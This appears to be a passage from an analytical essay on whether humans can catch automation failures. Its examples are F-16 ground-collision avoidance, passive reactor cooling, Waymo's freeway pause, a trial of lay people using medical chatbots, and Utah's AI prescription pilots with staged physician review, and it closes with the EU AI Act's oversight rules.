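Its record looks good. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave the same totals, as minimums, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. These are the maker's own figures, and each "save" depends on judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That judgement is hard to doubt for an unconscious student, but may be less clear for a distracted pilot.

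An expert at AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop Auto GCAS, says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for F-16 Block 40 and 50 models. The claim does not cover every F-16. In December 2020, an Air National Guard pilot in Michigan became disoriented at night in cloud and flew an F-16C into a forest. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) lists the loss of GPS tracking, which the pilot had been trying to fix, as a contributing factor. Auto GCAS also relies on GPS, so a GPS fault is another possible common-cause failure because it could distract a pilot and weaken the automatic safeguard at the same time.

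### Three days without an operator

Shutting down a nuclear reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at around 6% of full power at first and about 0.5% after a day. That is enough to melt the fuel if cooling stops. Many older plants remove this heat with powered pumps. At Fukushima, the tsunami knocked out most of the power supply.

Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor uses gravity, evaporation and the natural circulation of water to remove heat. Water from a tank above the steel containment vessel runs down the outside and carries heat away as it evaporates. The design should keep the reactor safe for 72 hours without operator action or outside power. After that, people have to replenish the water. Although the system is called passive, it still needs certain valves to open at the start.

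Seventy-two hours is 144 times as long as the nuclear industry's 30-minute rule requires. That should give a crew ample time to diagnose a problem, although an earthquake that damages the plant could also delay outside help.

Such a plant may need fewer operator skills in an emergency. The NRC's new framework, Part 53, as proposed in October 2024, would let some plants use operators who hold a general licence instead of one that the NRC grants to each person. To qualify, a plant would have to deal with accidents without relying on human action. Somebody would still have to be responsible for the reactor at all times and be able to shut it down.

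The proposal also required that no credible human error, whether of omission or commission, could disable the plant's safety functions. Even if a plant needs no help from its operators, they can endanger it by turning off what protects it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back emergency cooling water that had started automatically.

### Driverless cars on the freeway

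A driverless car has no one at the wheel to take over, so it has to reach a safe stop by itself. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, also has remote staff who can respond when a car sends a request for advice, for example about how to get around an obstruction. The car normally keeps driving itself while the staff answer.

Remote advice works best when the car can wait for it. At 65 mph, a car covers about 290 metres in the ten seconds that someone might need to look at the cameras and reply. It could stop and wait on a quiet street, but stopping on a freeway may be more dangerous than continuing. The car also has to detect that it needs help, which it is unlikely to do if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

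On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that, in another incident, a car tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. The DMV called the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety. The entries had continued despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective steps after similar incidents in May.

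Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else it offered them. The service had operated in five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Waymo told EconoTimes that it will continue testing with trained specialists (*Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026).

This withdrawal shows one drawback of removing the driver. If a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may read it correctly, but cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake, as three apparently did on Route 101. Shared software also lets a good correction reach every car at once, which is impossible with human drivers, but the corrections after May were not enough.

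Waymo's overall record is much better than these incidents suggest. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo also said nobody had been hurt in the freeway incidents. The analysis is the company's own, but the difference is large. The analysis is less informative about deaths. US traffic kills slightly more than one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only a few fatal crashes over that distance.

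A driverless car can also be safer than a human driver on average but more dangerous in some places. Suppose that work zones make up one mile in 1,000, and that human drivers have the same injury crash rate there as elsewhere. If a driverless car has 20 times as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers in work zones but 84% fewer everywhere else, it still has 82% fewer overall. The DMV could therefore be right to restrict freeway driving even if Waymo's cars prevent many injuries overall. To decide whether the cars are worse than people in work zones, the DMV would need to know how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

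### Who handles the unexpected?

The main argument for keeping a person is that people can handle events designers did not foresee. The first Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed, yet they stopped it and landed. An automatic system could not have gained the same flexibility from any list of failures.

The Waymo incidents are weaker evidence for this argument than they may seem, because designers can easily foresee lane closures and patrol cars that slow traffic. The software failed to handle them properly, which is a different problem from failing to imagine them.

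A person's ingenuity also helps only if the person is present and able to act in time. The student's instructor knew exactly what was wrong but could not move the controls of the falling aircraft. The Air Force pilots beside the Learjet were in much the same position. A remote adviser who finds the right answer for 90% of failures, but delivers only 10% of those answers in time, would rescue 9% of failures.

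Automation doesn't always have to identify the cause of a problem either. Auto GCAS responds when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. Hobbs and colleagues treat this as a general advantage of such safeguards, which check where the system is heading and so don't depend on how the main controller works, whether it is a person or a computer. Designers of such a safeguard have to anticipate the dangerous outcome, but not everything that could cause it.

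The system cannot handle an outcome that nobody put on the list. Auto GCAS, for example, does not prevent mid-air collisions, and AFRL has developed a separate system for that. People remain useful for such gaps, particularly when they have time to think. An engineer may work out an unfamiliar reactor fault in three days, but not in ten seconds, the time in which the student's aircraft lost 9,000 feet. Keeping the system in a safe state for longer can therefore make people more useful without making them more skilled.

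## Do lay people catch the errors of medical AI?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a stomach ache usually has more time to think than the pilot of a falling aircraft, but may not know enough to judge the answer. The person and the chatbot form a system in which the person supplies the facts, the chatbot interprets them, and the person decides what to do. The person is also the only safeguard against errors.

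### A trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this system in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

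The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
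| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The chatbots did not help. The control group picked the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

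People using GPT-4o missed the relevant conditions more than 65% of the time. If their errors were independent of the AI's, as Radpour assumes, the rate would have been about 3%.

The participants also seem to have introduced more errors than they corrected. GPT-4o alone picked the right course of action in 64.7% of cases, and people using it did so in fewer than 44.2%. Even if they corrected none of its errors, they must have gone wrong in nearly a third of the cases it would have got right alone, and in more if they corrected some. One can't tell from the overall figures how many errors they corrected.

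### Where the right answers got lost

On average, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. Participants then left it out of their final answers at least half the time, so the share of final answers that named a relevant condition was another 34 points lower.

Missing facts probably explain much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) helps to explain why. People in that study had trouble judging whether they had described their symptoms well enough, and tried to remember the questions doctors usually ask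 to use as a checklist.

The second loss came after the chatbot had given a right answer, usually along with some wrong ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were right, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models made errors too, and some were much easier to catch than others. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number, which a person in Britain could easily recognise as wrong. In another scenario, two participants used very similar words to describe the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second person had no way of knowing that a slightly different message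 would have produced the opposite advice.

A few participants were good at catching the chatbot's errors. Some steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one apparently held back a fact to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. Others judged the chatbot by its tone, including one who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The participants were not ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. Real patients might try harder, but they might also be frightened or in pain, and they would have to put their own symptoms into words. The scoring may also exaggerate the loss of relevant conditions. Listing one relevant condition counted as a success, and participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to succeed. This problem does not affect the choice between five courses of action, where the gap between models and participants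 was smaller.

Tests without real users would have missed the problem. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario itself. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

### Chatbots that ask the questions

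Doctors don't expect patients to know which facts matter, so they ask. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested a chatbot that does the same. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people discussed their real symptoms with one of five randomly assigned versions of the chatbot, which was built on Gemini. One version let the user lead, as in an ordinary conversation with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Two asked for the standard facts of a medical history, and two chose their own questions.

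Clinicians then examined 517 cases in which the person had reported a diagnosis from a health professional. They judged whether the agent's five most likely conditions included it. The versions based on a standard history listed the diagnosis in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the four interviewing versions were 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. The agents also did better than clinicians who read the same conversations but could not ask their own questions.

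Interviewing therefore seems to recover many of the missing facts. But Breda and colleagues scored the agent's list and did not test what people did after reading it, so the study offers little evidence about the second loss. If interviewing raised the share of conversations in which Bean's chatbots mentioned a relevant condition from 69% to 95%, but participants still kept only half of these right answers, about 48% would name a relevant condition. That is roughly the same share as in the control group, which had no chatbot. The accuracy figures also cover only people who had received a diagnosis and reported it, fewer than one in ten of those who completed a conversation.

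*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) also tested chatbots, but on an easier task, helping people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The study, offered to 5,960 US adults in the Google Health app, compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two that led people through the preparation. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient and about as safe. Participants more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Their confidence does not mean that they would notice an error, but they see a doctor next, who can ask about anything the chatbot missed.

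*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* comes closer to measuring what people do with the advice. It covers 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom-checking website, and includes what users said they intended to do afterwards. But users chose between a questionnaire and a conversational AI, so any difference in intentions between the two groups could reflect differences in the people who chose each one.

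### Have stronger models narrowed the gap?

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) tested two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on ten simulated cases, with no lay people taking part. Both models recognised all five emergencies, while the online symptom checker of Britain's National Health Service rated one as less urgent than it was. With only five emergencies, the models' true miss rate could still be as high as 45%.

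None of these later studies repeats Bean's comparison between people who decide with a chatbot and people who decide without one, on cases where doctors have already settled the right answer, so it is still unknown whether the models of late 2026 have narrowed the gap.

The trial suggests that most of the improvement in identifying conditions would have to come from better questions and clearer advice. When the models had all the facts, they could already name a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so greater medical knowledge could add at most five points. A more knowledgeable model could help much more with choosing a course of action, which the models alone got right only 56% of the time.

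### Withdrawing the doctor in stages

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. The patient answers questions and scans their face with Nolla Health's app, which produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot covers treatments applied to the skin for mild to moderate acne, and that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, gives the company's plan for withdrawing the human backstop:

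| Stage | What physicians review | What they can catch |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | A wrong choice for the reported facts, before it does harm |
| Up to 500 patients | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | The same errors, perhaps after days of treatment |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Errors that recur, and about one in ten isolated errors |

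To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These conditions are sensible, but even if none of 500 patients has a serious event, the true rate could be one in 170. The agreement figure may also be inflated, because physicians who see the AI's choice first are susceptible to automation bias. A better test would have the physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

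In the final stage, rare errors may take a while to appear. If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a certain error in five of them, the monthly sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of those errors.

No stage reliably catches a fact that the patient left out. Suppose a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, and the AI prescribes a retinoid cream, a common acne treatment that doctors usually avoid in pregnancy. A physician working from the same answers and photographs would probably approve it. A second physician adds little protection when working from the same incomplete information.

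Once routine review ends, the patient also has to trigger most of the remaining checks, by reporting a side effect or messaging a physician. Patients can notice that a cream burns, but they may not realise that the rash was never acne. This is more acceptable because the wrong cream for mild acne will seldom do lasting harm. The state also gave the company a reason to ask good questions, because Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts 12 months, forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

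The stakes are higher in an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a similar review schedule, in which physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's physicians, but the state has begun an independent review.

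A pharmacist's objection in Drug Topics (2026) concerns an error that those reviewers could easily miss. When a patient asks to renew lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, a pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure, but neither the AI nor a physician who reads the case a week later can. According to HealthExec's *2 plane crashes, 5 warning points for AI-eager radiology*, radiologists John Mongan and Marc Kohli concluded from the 737 MAX that an AI system should use all reasonably available inputs to check that its data are valid. For lisinopril, that could mean requiring a recent reading from a pharmacy before each renewal.

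In an April 2026 letter, Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

### What European law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

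- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

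Under the EU AI Act, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for the high-risk requirements on such products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of these devices.

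A hospital can meet the competence requirement by choosing and training its radiologists. Patients at home are likely to know less than radiologists, but the requirement does not apply to them, because the Act's duties for users do not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A general-purpose chatbot may also fall outside Article 14, since it is normally a medical device only if its maker intends it for medical use.

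Requiring patients to pass a test would be a poor solution because it would exclude many of the people who have the most trouble seeing a doctor. Most patients can't judge a diagnosis, but they can correct facts about themselves and notice when they get worse. A chatbot could list the facts behind its advice ("not pregnant, no regular medicines, pain began yesterday"), ask the patient to correct them, and say which changes mean the patient should see a doctor. This would help with omissions only if the list included the facts that patients tend to leave out.

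A maker can also measure how well patients do this job. It could plant errors in the advice it gives lay volunteers, then measure what share of the errors they catch and how often they reject correct advice. These are the two rates in the backstop formula, r and c. If volunteers rarely catch a certain kind of error, the safety case should not rely on patients to catch it, and the maker needs another safeguard.
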